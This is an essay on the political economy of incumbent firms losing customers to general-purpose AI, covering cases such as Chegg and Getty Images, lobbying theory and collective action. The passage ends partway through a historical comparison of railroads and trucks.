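# Sudden Collapse of Established Firms and the Politics of AI Regulation

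## What the sudden collapse of a firm is, and how firms act in politics

The sudden collapse of a firm is the loss of most of its revenue or value within about three years because its customers switch to a new technology. It happens to incumbents, firms already established in a market when a new technology or rival arrives. Such collapses happened long before computing, but interest in them has grown since chatbots came into general use in late 2022. Chatbots run on general-purpose models, AI models that can do many kinds of task and so compete with many kinds of business. Chegg, a homework-help company whose students moved to chatbots, is among the best-known examples.

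Firms in this position have lawyers, a grievance against AI companies and, for a while, money. That makes them plausible allies for people who want AI regulated. But a failing firm may instead sue for damages, sell its data to the AI company that is driving it out of business, or close without legislators noticing. The rules it wants also often differ from those that AI safety advocates want.

### Events that resemble a sudden collapse

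The three-year limit in the definition is somewhat arbitrary, but it picks out cases where income disappears faster than a firm can pay down its debts, rebuild its product or get a law passed. The cause matters as much as the speed, and news coverage tends to mix sudden collapse with other kinds of trouble.

Gradual job loss is the most familiar of these. *The AI Casualty Ledger* (Tripathi, 2026) reports that headcount at Wipro, a large Indian technology-services company, fell by 6,716 in one quarter of 2026, after the company said AI had freed capacity equal to 20,000 employees. It notes that resignations, transfers and delayed hiring also lower headcount. Wipro is still in business, and its shareholders may well gain if AI lets it do the same work with fewer people, so they have little reason to fight the technology, whatever its staff think. In a sudden collapse, both owners and staff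 lose, so they can lobby together.

Repricing is a fall in a firm's share or loan prices because investors expect losses that its accounts do not yet show. Software firms went through one in early 2026, nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse" after SaaS, software that customers rent by subscription. There was no comparable wave of bankruptcies. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Application software leads private IT sector bankruptcy filings* (2026) reports 30 filings by private US technology companies in 2025, half of them from makers of application software. It reports two from application software makers in the first quarter of 2026, down from an average of about four a quarter the year before. Bankruptcies lag behind prices, and the count leaves out listed companies, so the investors may still be right. But a repricing can happen while customers are still paying as usual. That period is probably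 the most interesting one for politics, because the firm has been warned but still has its income.

The hardest case to separate is a bankruptcy that people blame on AI but that has another cause. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, announced in October 2026 that it would restructure under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it settles with its creditors. Tripathi counted Getty among AI's casualties. That reading fits the share price, which had fallen to 12 cents by the end of September, according to Rijo's *NYSE halts Getty Images trading after shares fall to 12 cents* (2026). But it does not fit the sales, since second-quarter revenue was $229.1 million, down only 2.5% on the year, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026), and the operating margin was still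 14.1%.

Getty had $2.07 billion of debt and $51.6 million of cash, by Rijo's figures. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11* (2026), blames the debt and the cost of a failed $3.7 billion merger with its rival Shutterstock. Getty's net interest bill rose from $131 million a year to $156 million, and then to $198 million in the latest twelve months. The latest rise alone cost Getty $42 million, more than the roughly $24 million it would lose if a 2.5% fall in sales lasted all year.

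Debt also explains how the shares could lose nearly all their value while the customers stayed. If a hypothetical firm is worth $2.2 billion and owes $2 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $200 million, and a 10% fall in the firm's value wipes that out. So "value" in the definition has to be read together with the cause of the loss. Getty's shareholders lost most of their value, but customers leaving en masse was not the main reason.

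AI did play some part. Stout says it has badly hit iStock, Getty's cheaper line of generic pictures. According to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), Getty's management also cited generative AI's effect on customers who arrive through search engines, along with merger costs and legal bills. Lenders who fear AI might charge more, which would make AI partly and indirectly responsible for a failure caused by debt, but nothing in Stout's account of the interest bill points to this.

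Other cases are easier to judge. Wiser Solutions, a San Francisco company selling retail-pricing software, filed for bankruptcy in April 2026. AI is not among its stated reasons, as PETITION's *New Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Filing* (2026) points out, although the company looked like a victim of the SaaSpocalypse. It blamed about $563 million of debt and preferred equity, and eleven acquisitions that it never integrated, according to Bondoro's *Filing Alert* (2026). Character.AI, also on Tripathi's list, is a chatbot company and so not an incumbent. It went bankrupt because of legal and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

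### Creative destruction, and why AI spreads it

The economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the phrase "creative destruction" in 1942. He meant that capitalism grows by replacing its own products, methods and firms with new ones, so the ruin of old businesses is part of how living standards rise. The gains go to the new firms and, in small amounts, to each of their many customers, while the losses fall on a much smaller group of owners and workers. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) distinguishes two threats that innovation poses to incumbents, which are losing their rents and ceasing to exist. Rent here means income above what is needed to keep a firm or asset in its present use. A firm that stands to lose rent has a reason to defend it through politics, and economists have built formal models of when doing so is worthwhile.

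Most technologies disrupt only one industry or a few, as trucks did when they took freight from railroads. A general-purpose AI model can write, translate, draw, program and answer questions, so its developer can sell one product to many industries instead of building a new one for each. Beraja and Yuchtman compare AI with electricity and expect it to disrupt digital services, healthcare, finance and even manufacturing. They also cite a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect up to 80% of the US workforce, with 19% of workers seeing over half of their tasks affected. These figures are about tasks, not firms, and a firm can survive a great deal of change in its tasks. The most exposed firms are presumably those whose whole product is the output of such tasks.

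### Why some losers organize and others do not

The standard account of who lobbies comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it. If a tariff raises the price of a crop, every farmer who grows it benefits, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign for it, so each farmer does better by letting the others pay. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

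An industry with few firms can overcome this free-rider problem. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to an industry and lobbying for it costs $5 million (both figures are invented). If the industry has two equal firms, each gains $50 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign alone. None would do so in an industry of a thousand equal firms, where each gains only $100,000. In general, one of *n* equal firms acts alone only if the total benefit divided by *n* exceeds the cost. A few large firms with much at stake will therefore tend to beat a large public whose members each have little at stake, even when the public's total loss is larger than the firms' total gain.

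Large groups can still organize if they have rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has paid, which Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls selective incentives. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer certification, journals and insurance. Working out such incentives usually takes "quite some time", and a firm in sudden collapse has about three years, so in practice it will act through whatever trade association it already had when the trouble began.

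In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argue that Olson was wrong about the effect of group size in most politics. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. When it does, extra beneficiaries help, because a bigger group is more likely to contain a member with both the motive and the money to pay for everyone. If one member in a hundred is like that, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing one, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is virtually certain to.

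The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Olson also expected the member with the largest stake to pay while the rest rode free, which he called the "exploitation of the great by the small". For industries facing AI, it matters whether any single firm has enough at stake, and enough cash, to pay for the others. Such a firm is more likely to exist somewhere because the threat is broad, but it may not want the same rule as the other firms.

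A firm that loses its market can organize politically more easily than workers who lose their jobs, because it has in-house lawyers, hired lobbyists and managers who can quickly decide on a campaign. But the firm may close before the campaign ends. Wiser had repeatedly missed payroll before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bondoro, and a company that can't pay its staff does not fund a campaign in Congress. Bankruptcy can also bring in new owners, who may not share the old ones' political aims. Getty's restructuring gives the whole company to the Getty family and affiliates of Koch Equity Development, an investment firm, according to Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026).

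Displaced workers are still there after the shock, and they can still vote. But Olson described the unemployed as "nowhere organized for collective action". They have no workplace to picket and no job that a union could make conditional on membership. Workers displaced by AI may have a little more political influence. Beraja and Yuchtman note that generative AI threatens well-paid office workers more than earlier automation did. They think the economic case for helping these workers is weaker than it was for factory workers, but the political pressure to help them may be greater because highly paid people have more influence.

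### Where political power comes from

The political economist Steven Callander gives a more detailed list of what a group needs. His subject is the AI industry and its race with policymakers, but the list works for any industry. An interest group has to be organized, and after that its power depends on four things, according to Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*:

- numbers: how many votes lie within the firm or industry and the businesses that supply it and sell its products
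- message: how sympathetic the public is
- money
- location, which Callander calls coverage: where the votes are, given the electoral rule in force

None of these grows in strict proportion to a firm's size in the market. A software company with a billion dollars in sales may have a few thousand staff in one city, while a poorer industry with a shop in every district has someone local who can visit each legislator.

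Sudden collapse affects money, numbers, message and location differently. Money goes first, since revenue pays for lobbyists and a high share price makes political spending easy. Callander points to the crypto industry, which used its high market valuations to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Numbers shrink with each round of layoffs, although the people laid off can still vote. The message may improve, because the public tends to feel more for a dying local business than for a profitable one. Location hardly changes. If this is right, a collapsing industry can go on getting help after its money has gone if it has a good message and well-placed votes, but not if it relied on money alone.

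### What a threatened firm can seek

A firm that sees its customers leaving has roughly six options, and it can try several at once.

- It can seek protection, a rule that shields incumbents by limiting, taxing or burdening the new technology. Nevada's excise tax on connecting passengers with driverless cars, which Beraja and Yuchtman mention, is a burden of this type, whoever asked for it.
- It can ask for compensation, money paid to the losers while the new technology is allowed to spread.
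- It can seek payment for its inputs, usually through a licensing deal, a contract under which an AI company pays for content, data or access.
- It can sue. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and Getty sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, over its pictures.
- It can form a partnership with the newcomer. Uber, whose drivers compete with driverless cars, offers rides in cars run by the driverless-car company Waymo.
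- It can do nothing in politics, and cut costs, sell itself or close.

Olson's free-rider problem applies to protective laws, because they cover every incumbent in the industry and each firm has a reason to let the rest pay for the lobbying. It doesn't apply to licence fees, which go only to the firm that signed the contract. It applies partly to lawsuits, since only the firm that sued receives damages but a favourable precedent helps every similar firm. A management with two years of cash left and one large archive will probably prefer a licence deal or a lawsuit, even if a protective law would be worth more to its industry as a whole. A deal also changes what the firm wants from regulation, because once an AI company is paying it, a rule that slows that company down may cost it money.

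### Which AI rules matter to such a firm

"AI regulation" covers several kinds of law, and a firm can be passionate about one and indifferent to the next.

Frontier safety rules are laws that require testing, reporting or safeguards from developers of the most capable AI models. They do very little for an established firm that is losing customers to AI, because a model that passes every safety test can still answer homework questions or generate a picture of a family at breakfast. Only a rule that held back new models for years, or made them much more expensive, would bring customers back, and by then existing models might already have taken the firm's business.

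Copyright law decides whether AI companies must pay for the text and pictures they train on. Beraja and Yuchtman call such material a contestable input, a resource that became valuable before the rights to it were settled. OpenAI argues in response to the Times that its training is fair use, the US doctrine that allows limited use of copyrighted work without permission. Firms that own content could earn substantial sums from licensing it. A call-centre operator or a translation agency owns little that it could license, and still loses its customers.

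Competition law restrains dominant firms and blocks some mergers. A publisher can use it to complain about AI answers, which are text written by a search engine or chatbot that replaces a visit to the website it draws on. But the law also constrains established firms. Stout writes that the UK regulator would clear Getty's purchase of Shutterstock only if Shutterstock sold its editorial business, and that Getty dropped the deal. Firms in shrinking industries often want to merge, so they may ask for weaker competition law in their own industries and tougher enforcement against AI companies.

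Professional licensing reserves certain work, such as practising law or medicine, for people with a credential. This protection is already law, so its beneficiaries only have to stop a legislature from making an exception for machines. They are unusually well placed to do so, because doctors and lawyers were among Olson's main examples of large groups that had found selective incentives.

Callander asks whether rules should apply to AI models or to the applications built with them. Many incumbents now build products on other companies' models, so rules on applications would apply to them too. They could then join the AI companies in opposing those rules.

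Preemption occurs when a national law overrides state or local laws on the same subject. It may remove a threatened firm's protection if that protection comes from a state licensing rule or a state tax on the new technology, but it doesn't affect a national copyright claim. An industry that employs many people in one state can sometimes get what it wants from that state's legislature, but has a much harder time if preemption moves the decision to Congress.

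## When failing industries lobby and when they stop

Governments tend to help declining industries more than growing ones. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) point out in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* that the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, which are agriculture, textiles, clothing, footwear, steel and shipbuilding, have all shrunk for decades. The US semiconductor industry won protection while it was growing, but the help went mainly to memory chips, where American firms were losing ground. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar treaty on world trade, similarly lets a country shield an established industry that imports are injuring but has no general exception for promoting a growing one.

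This is puzzling if money buys policy. A growing industry has more to spend, and a politician should value its dollars as much as a steel mill's. If declining industries have some hidden political advantage, firms that lose their customers to AI might have it too.

Governments may help failing industries partly out of sympathy. The economist Max Corden suggested that governments care much more about preventing large falls in income than about producing gains. The economist Anne Krueger added that people care more about individuals they can identify. A subsidy to a dying factory saves the jobs of known people, while nobody knows yet who will get the jobs that a growing industry creates. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud accept that sympathy may explain a good deal, but it doesn't explain which losers get help. The real wages of unskilled US workers fell substantially in the 1980s, but only a few well-organized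 groups, such as clothing workers, obtained protection.

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik's explanation does not depend on sympathy. Suppose 45% of workers are in one sector and 55% in another, and a reform would help the first sector, hurt the second, and move 15% of all workers from the second to the first. The sector that gains would then have 60% of workers. But each worker in the second sector has only about a 27% chance (15 in 55) of moving, so all 55% may oppose the reform. Voters could oppose AI for the same reason even if most people would eventually benefit from it, but the puzzle here is about firms.

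### What a politician charges for protection

Most later work on the puzzle starts from the model in *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994). In this model, a politician maximizes *C + aW*, where *C* is total contributions from lobbies and *W* is public welfare measured in money. The weight *a* is the number of dollars the politician must receive to accept one dollar of harm to the public. Each organized industry offers a schedule of contributions, one for each tariff level, and the politician then picks the tariffs. An industry therefore has to pay *a* times the harm that its tariff does, and keeps the rest of what it gains.

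A small tariff is a bargain for the industry on these terms. In an invented example, an industry sells 100 units, and each increase of 1 in the price cuts the country's imports by one unit. A tariff of *t* gives the industry 100*t*. Consumers lose more than that, but most of their loss goes to the industry or the treasury, so the net harm to the public is only *t*²/2. Raising the tariff from 1 to 10 increases the industry's gain from 100 to 1,000 and the net harm from 0.5 to 50. If the industry must contribute *a* times the net harm, it does best with a tariff of 100/*a*. When *a* is 50, that is a tariff of 2, which earns the industry 200 and costs it 100 in contributions.

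The 100 in that formula is the industry's output, so a bigger industry should get a higher tariff. That makes the puzzle worse, since a declining industry's output is falling.

Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, tested Grossman and Helpman's model against the pattern of US protection in 1983 and found that it fitted. But they estimated the weight *a* at between 50 and 88, which they called surprisingly high. A politician with such a weight is close to a guardian of the public interest. There is also some doubt about what the fit proves, because Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which organized industries get import quotas whenever imports surge, and the standard test still gave results consistent with the model. The simpler rule is close to saying that organized losers get help, which is what needs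 explaining.

### Why losers can keep what they win

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud keep the politician from Grossman and Helpman's model and add the entry of new firms. To open a business in their model, an owner must pay a sunk cost, which covers things like product development, training and advertising and cannot be recovered on leaving. New firms enter an industry until the value of a firm there falls to the cost of entering.

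Suppose it costs 100 to enter an industry and investors want a 10% return, so a firm has to earn 10 a year to be worth starting (these figures are invented too). In a growing industry, firms already earn 10. If they lobby for a subsidy worth 3 a year each, profits rise to 13 and new firms enter until profits fall back to 10. The existing firms paid for the lobbying but lose the gain to competition. In a declining industry, where firms earn only 4, the same subsidy lifts profits to 7. Nobody will spend 100 to earn 7, so the existing firms keep the whole gain. Firms in declining industries therefore have more reason to lobby, even though they have less money.

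This advantage is limited because new firms also enter a declining industry once protection raises profits above 10, the normal return on the sunk capital in this example. A firm earning 4 can therefore gain at most 6 a year from lobbying, and a firm earning just under 10 can gain almost nothing.

The model has a second equilibrium, in which growing industries also lobby. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud think firms would avoid it, because lobbying in good years draws in extra competitors who are still there when demand falls. Their argument is stronger if newcomers can receive the subsidy for a while without helping to pay for the lobbying, since existing firms then lose money by lobbying in good years.

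In this model, even with protection, firms close faster than new ones open after a permanent fall in demand. If demand keeps falling, the industry eventually disappears under reasonable assumptions, though later than it would have without its lobby.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is thin. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud cite work in progress with Virginia Di Ninio that uses US data to relate lobbying expenditure to falls in demand and to how much of an industry's capital is sunk. A fall in demand was a statistically significant predictor of lobbying only in combination with sunk capital. This matches the theory, but the result held only in "some specifications", so other reasonable versions of the test did not show it.

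Industries that can keep newcomers out are an exception to the rule about growing industries, because they can hold on to what they win by lobbying even while they grow. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud give the example of medicine, where the profession controls entry through its standards. They conclude that combining protection with limits on entry will produce more lobbying from everyone. By this reasoning, doctors and lawyers have a motive to lobby against AI now, before they have lost any business to it, while most other incumbents would only have one later.

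### Adjusting or lobbying

A firm whose market is shrinking can spend its money on lobbying, or on cutting capacity and moving into another business. *The Political Economy of Declining Industries* (Brainard and Verdier, 1993) models this choice and shows how one year's decision affects the next.

In the model, an industry sells at the world price, which falls permanently and leaves the industry with more capacity than it can profitably use. Closing capacity costs money, and closing twice as much in one year costs four times as much, so the industry spreads the contraction over many years. Without politics, it would shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, until its costs matched the new price.

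Suppose the industry can also lobby a politician like Grossman and Helpman's. In the simplest version of the model, the politician raises the price by the industry's output divided by *a*, as in the tariff example above. The higher price makes contraction less urgent, so the industry closes less capacity this year. It then enters next year with more output than it would otherwise have had, which makes lobbying more worthwhile and brings more protection. Brainard and Verdier use this to explain why the best predictor of an industry's protection is its past protection. After the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, the US industries that best resisted tariff cuts were those that already had high tariffs, even after allowing for how fast they were growing.

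In this model, protection still declines as the industry contracts, but neither protection nor the industry's size falls all the way to its free-market level. The remaining gap depends on *a*. With Goldberg and Maggi's estimates of 50 to 88, Brainard and Verdier's formula implies that the industry ends up only 1 to 2% larger than under free trade. US tariffs on clothing have often been several times 2%, so either those estimates of *a* are too high or the model leaves out much of what makes protection attractive to politicians.

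A larger fall in the world price leads to a higher tariff as a percentage of that price. The industry still has the factories it built for the old price, so it has as much output to protect as before and more painful contraction ahead. Lobbying to delay that contraction is therefore worth more.

So far the industry never stops lobbying. Cassing and Hillman (1986), in *Shifting Comparative Advantage and Senescent Industry Collapse*, had instead predicted that an industry shrinks gradually under protection until it suddenly loses that protection and collapses. Brainard and Verdier object that this result came from the shape Cassing and Hillman assumed for the curve linking the tariff to the number of workers in the industry. But Brainard and Verdier can produce a similar collapse by adding a fixed yearly cost of lobbying, which covers things like lobbyists' fees and keeping up political connections,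 and doesn't fall as the industry shrinks.

The industry lobbies forever if the fixed cost of lobbying is low enough, and never starts if it is very high. In between, it lobbies for some years while it contracts slowly, until it is so small that lobbying costs more than it brings in. It then stops lobbying, the politician drops the tariff to zero, and the industry contracts much faster. Brainard and Verdier said that only evidence could settle whether real industries decline smoothly or in this abrupt way, and they knew of no systematic study of the question.

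### A worked example of how long a lobby lasts

Suppose a hypothetical industry starts with 100 units of capacity. Protection is worth 1 a year for each unit, and a lobby costs 40 a year however big the industry is.

| | Capacity in year 1 | Capacity in year 9 | Capacity in year 10 | When lobbying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity shrinks 10% a year | 100 | 43 | 39 | Years 1 to 9 |
| Capacity falls at once to 30 | 30 | 30 or less | 30 or less | Never |
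| Price falls by 70%, capacity then shrinks 10% a year | 100 | 43 | 39 | Years 1 to 9 |

The slowly shrinking industry gains about 613 from protection over nine years and spends 360 on lobbying for it. In year ten, protection would bring in 39 and lobbying would cost 40, so the industry stops lobbying. The industry that falls to 30 in the first year has lost more, and its owners and staff are presumably angrier, but lobbying would cost them 40 a year and bring in only 30.

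A price shock works differently from a loss of capacity. If the price falls from 10 to 3 but all 100 units remain, protection worth 1 a unit brings in 100 in the first year, and the lobby pays. The same protection rises from 10% of the price to 33%, so it makes more difference to whether a plant can stay open. Brainard and Verdier's result also suggests that the politician will grant a higher percentage than before.

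AI can cause either kind of loss. A translation agency whose clients stay but pay a third of the old rate has had a price shock, and it still has translators and clients to protect. A subscription website whose users leave for a chatbot is closer to the industry that fell to 30. It still has its servers, but capacity in the example means sales that protection could make more profitable, and the website has lost those sales. Protection could still help if a rule that made chatbots more expensive brought the users back. That seems unlikely once people are used to a free substitute, although a law could make a school or an employer stop using one.

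The example may exaggerate what lobbying costs a large company. Half of the listed US firms that lobby spend less than about $164,000 a year on it, according to *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013). A company with a billion dollars in sales could pay that until the week it closed. But a campaign to pass a new law against well-funded opponents costs far more, and a collapsing firm would have to justify that larger sum.

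### Losing income and losing power

All these models treat protection as a way to keep income. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues instead that the groups that block a new technology are those that fear losing political power. A group that loses income but has no power cannot block the technology. A group that has power and expects to keep it can let the technology in and then use its power to take a share of the gains. But if the technology would take away the group's power, the group could not be sure of getting its share later, so it has reason to block the technology while it still can.

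A follow-up paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), argues that elites block development only when political competition is limited and their own position is under threat. Elites are unlikely to block it when they face strong competition or are so secure that change can't dislodge them. The paper uses this to explain why the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industrialization in the nineteenth century while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialized.

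Very few firms facing AI have the kind of political power a landed aristocracy had. Most are only economic losers, and on this theory they will have to find a politically powerful ally or accept the outcome. The theory is more relevant to governments and to parties whose supporters AI might displace.

Comin and Hobijn (2005), in the first version of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, explain why it is hard for the winners from a new technology to pay the losers to step aside. Before the technology arrives, the firms that will profit from it may not exist yet, so there is nobody to pay. Once the technology has spread, the old industry has lost the influence that made it worth paying, and the new firms have no reason to keep an earlier promise. Incumbents that want money from AI companies should therefore try to get it in a signed contract while they can still cause those companies trouble.

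### Two centuries of lobbies and new technologies

In a later version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2006) tested whether lobbies slow down technology. Their data cover 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001, from spinning machines and steamships to mobile phones and industrial robots. They had no record of how much anyone lobbied, so they needed an indirect test.

The test depends on separating technologies that had a close rival already in use from those that were so much better than their predecessors that no plausible barrier would have stopped them. Mobile phones belong to the first group. They were only about a third more productive than fixed phones by the estimate Comin and Hobijn used, so a modest barrier might have kept customers with the old product. The Bessemer process belongs to the second. It made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible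 method took about two weeks to make 50 pounds.

If lobbies matter, a political system that is easy to lobby should slow down the first kind of technology much more than the second. Comin and Hobijn used four measures of how easy a country is to lobby:

- how free the legislature is to act without outside checks
- how effective the courts are
- how democratic the country is
- whether the military rules it

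All four had the predicted effect. Technologies with a close rival spread more slowly under military rule and where legislatures faced few constraints, and faster in democracies and where courts were effective. These differences were smaller for technologies without a close rival. Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbies account for about half of the observed variation in how far technologies with a close rival had spread.

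That estimate is probably less certain than it seems. It attributes to lobbying any difference in how institutions affect the two groups of technologies, and it uses a measure of courts from 1980 to 1983 to represent two centuries. When Comin and Hobijn allowed each country to have its own fixed effect on each group of technologies, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant. The effect of a legislature with a free hand remained. This counts against the view that a strong legislature is always good for progress, because such a legislature can also do more for the firms that lobby it.

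Their historical cases illustrate the barriers. In nineteenth-century China, owners of river junks and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal opposed the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits or withheld the good terrain. At the end of the century, China had 829 km of railway and Spain had about 13 times as much, although China is about 19 times larger. Spain was not much more democratic than China for part of this period, but it had no navigable rivers and so no canal interests to oppose the railways. In Japan in the 1930s, older cotton-spinning firms got the government to limit output across the industry, with tighter limits on the newest machines.

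For a firm facing AI, the important part of the study may be the technologies that lobbies could not stop. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a new technology spreads at once if customers prefer it even when it is heavily regulated. They also find no reason to expect much lobbying where the old producers are many and small, because such producers earn too little rent to pay for it. The old industry in their model lobbies before the new technology arrives, when no rival is lobbying against it. A homework site or a small translation agency is poorly placed to block AI on all three counts, since its substitute is often free, its industry may have many small firms, and it had little warning in late 2022. A hospital system or a large legal publisher is better placed, because AI has to be much better than a doctor or a trusted database before customers will accept legal obstacles to using it.

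### Firms that already lobby

Kerr and colleagues give the best evidence on how easily a firm can start lobbying when it needs to. They followed 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006, and only 10% lobbied the federal government at any point in that period. A firm that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before.

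Large firms lobby more, and they stay large, so size explains some of this persistence. Kerr and colleagues therefore controlled for size, research spending and lasting differences between firms. Having lobbied last year still raised the chance of lobbying this year by 44 to 65 percentage points, depending on the method. They attribute this to the cost of getting started. A firm new to lobbying has to find lobbyists, teach them its business, learn the disclosure rules and get to know legislators. Once it has paid for this, it would rather keep lobbying than stop and risk having to pay again.

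A change in immigration law provided a cleaner test. The yearly limit on H-1B visas, which let US firms hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004 because an earlier law expired on schedule. Among 171 large patent-holding firms, the share lobbying on skilled immigration doubled that year, from 6% to 12%. All the firms that lobbied on it in 2004 had already lobbied on something in 2003. Firms that depended heavily on the visas but had no lobbying operation mostly stayed out, while some firms that barely used the visas joined in because they already had lobbyists. In the full sample of 3,260 firms, only Nike took up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the three years before.

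So an urgent need does not by itself make a firm start lobbying, at least not within three years. The incumbents that lobby on AI will probably be those that already had Washington offices in 2022, because they can redirect them quickly. In the study, 60% of firms that lobbied in two successive years changed their list of issues from one year to the next. A company that had never lobbied would probably have to work through a trade association, as Olson's account of collective action also suggests.

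The study is less informative about the last years of a firm's life because it includes only companies with complete data for the whole period, which excludes those that closed. Its reasoning suggests that the persistence should weaken near the end. Firms keep their lobbying operations going partly to avoid the cost of rebuilding them later, and a firm that expects to close won't need to rebuild.

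### What the trade models leave out

Most of these models describe factories facing cheaper imports. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument is weakened most when applied to AI, because it takes the cost of entering the industry as fixed, and AI often lowers that cost. In the earlier example, starting a firm cost 100, so an incumbent earning 4 a year could gain up to 6 more before it was worth anyone else entering. Suppose that AI cuts the cost to 20, because a newcomer can rent a general-purpose model and needs few staff. A firm then has to earn only 2 a year to be worth starting, so an incumbent earning 4 already attracts newcomers, and a subsidy for the industry would bring them in faster. Being a loser therefore no longer gives the incumbent a political advantage, unless the rule applies only to newcomers.

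Sunk costs protect some incumbents better than others. A hospital's buildings and licences are as expensive to copy as before. A library of written answers was also expensive to produce, but an AI model can now generate a rough equivalent cheaply, so the owner's investment no longer keeps competitors out.

Tariffs are also unusually convenient protection. A tariff targets foreign producers, who don't vote. Domestic buyers bear much of the cost, but they pay more for only one product. A rule that restrains a general-purpose model burdens every business and household that uses the model, including incumbents in other industries that have built it into their products. In Grossman and Helpman's terms, the harm to the public is large, and the lobby has to pay *a* times that harm. No single declining industry is likely to be able to afford that. A ban on AI in one licensed activity, such as giving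 legal advice, does much less harm and should cost much less to obtain. The theory therefore suggests that collapsing firms will ask for narrow rules about their own trade and leave general limits on AI development to others.

The incumbent also faces little political opposition in these models. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud assume that all firms in an industry act as one and that consumers do not organize. Brainard and Verdier model one industry and one politician, with no opposing lobby or rival party. An incumbent that wants to limit AI today would face AI companies that are already organized and far richer. Grossman and Helpman's framework allows several lobbies to bid against each other, so the incumbent would have to outbid the AI companies as well as make up for the harm to the public.

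The firms in these models can only adjust or lobby, but a publisher that does not lobby Congress may still be litigating or negotiating a licence.

The models also leave out a failing firm's shortage of cash and time. Brainard and Verdier consider firms that must pay for lobbying out of current profits, but they apply this to young, growing industries and assume that mature ones have savings from better years. A firm in sudden collapse may owe those savings to its lenders. The models also assume that the politician delivers protection in the same period that the industry pays for it, whereas a real bill can take years. Each US Congress lasts two years, and bills not passed by then lapse. A firm whose revenue halves every year would have a quarter of it left after those two years.

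## Railroads against trucks in the United States

American railroads lost freight to trucks over several decades rather than collapsing suddenly. They are a useful comparison because they had most of what a collapsing firm lacks, including time, steady revenue and lawyers in every state. Their record gives some idea of the most an incumbent can get from politics.

### How trucks took the freight

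The United States had about 700 trucks in 1904 and more than 600,000 in 1918, according to the Federal Bar Association (2015). Few of them left the cities at first, because engines were weak and country roads were bad. By 1930 trucks carried about 4% of intercity freight, according to an estimate used in the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). *The Motor Carrier Act of 1935* (1965), a Senate Committee on Commerce collection of recollections by people who had worked on that law or under it, gives an estimate of 9.2% for 1932, when railroads still had 73.9%. Both estimates are in ton-miles (tons multiplied by miles traveled).

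Ton-miles understate the railroads' losses because trucks took the better-paying traffic. Trucks competed best on short trips and small loads. The economist Thomas Gale Moore, in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* (1991), counts short hauls and high-value manufactured goods among the railroads' most lucrative business. By the late 1930s, companies that owned nearly a third of the country's track were in bankruptcy. The Depression probably contributed more to these bankruptcies than trucks did, since it reduced freight traffic of every kind.

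The railroads were still powerful. They carried most of the country's freight, and a bankrupt railroad normally kept running its trains under court supervision. They also had tracks and employees in every state, which gave them what Callander calls "location."

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal agency, had regulated the railroads since 1887. *Sunsetting the ICC* notes that truckers had no such regulator and could undercut the railroads' rates. Although this put the railroads at a disadvantage in the market, it helped them politically because they could ask for equal treatment, which sounded better than asking for a favour. They also already employed people to argue before commissions.

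### Limits on truck weight

The railroads first turned to the states for protection from trucks. Moore writes that railroad pressure and lawsuits were the main forces behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California began regulating them only after railroads sued its commission to force it to. But in 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not impose economic regulation of this kind on trucks that crossed state lines, which removed much of the railroads' protection.

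Weight limits were harder for truckers to escape, because they covered even trucks that needed no permit. Every state had weight limits by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler used these limits to test his theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler argued that industries want four things from the state: money, control over who may enter the industry, restraints on rival products, and help in fixing prices. His theory became known as regulatory capture, although his article does not use the phrase.

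If the theory is right, a state's weight limit should reflect the interests of the groups that cared about it. Stigler measured three things in each state in 1930:

- the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers, because farmers wanted to use heavy trucks themselves
- the average distance that railroads carried freight, because trucks threatened short hauls more than long ones
- the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface, because heavy trucks damage poor roads

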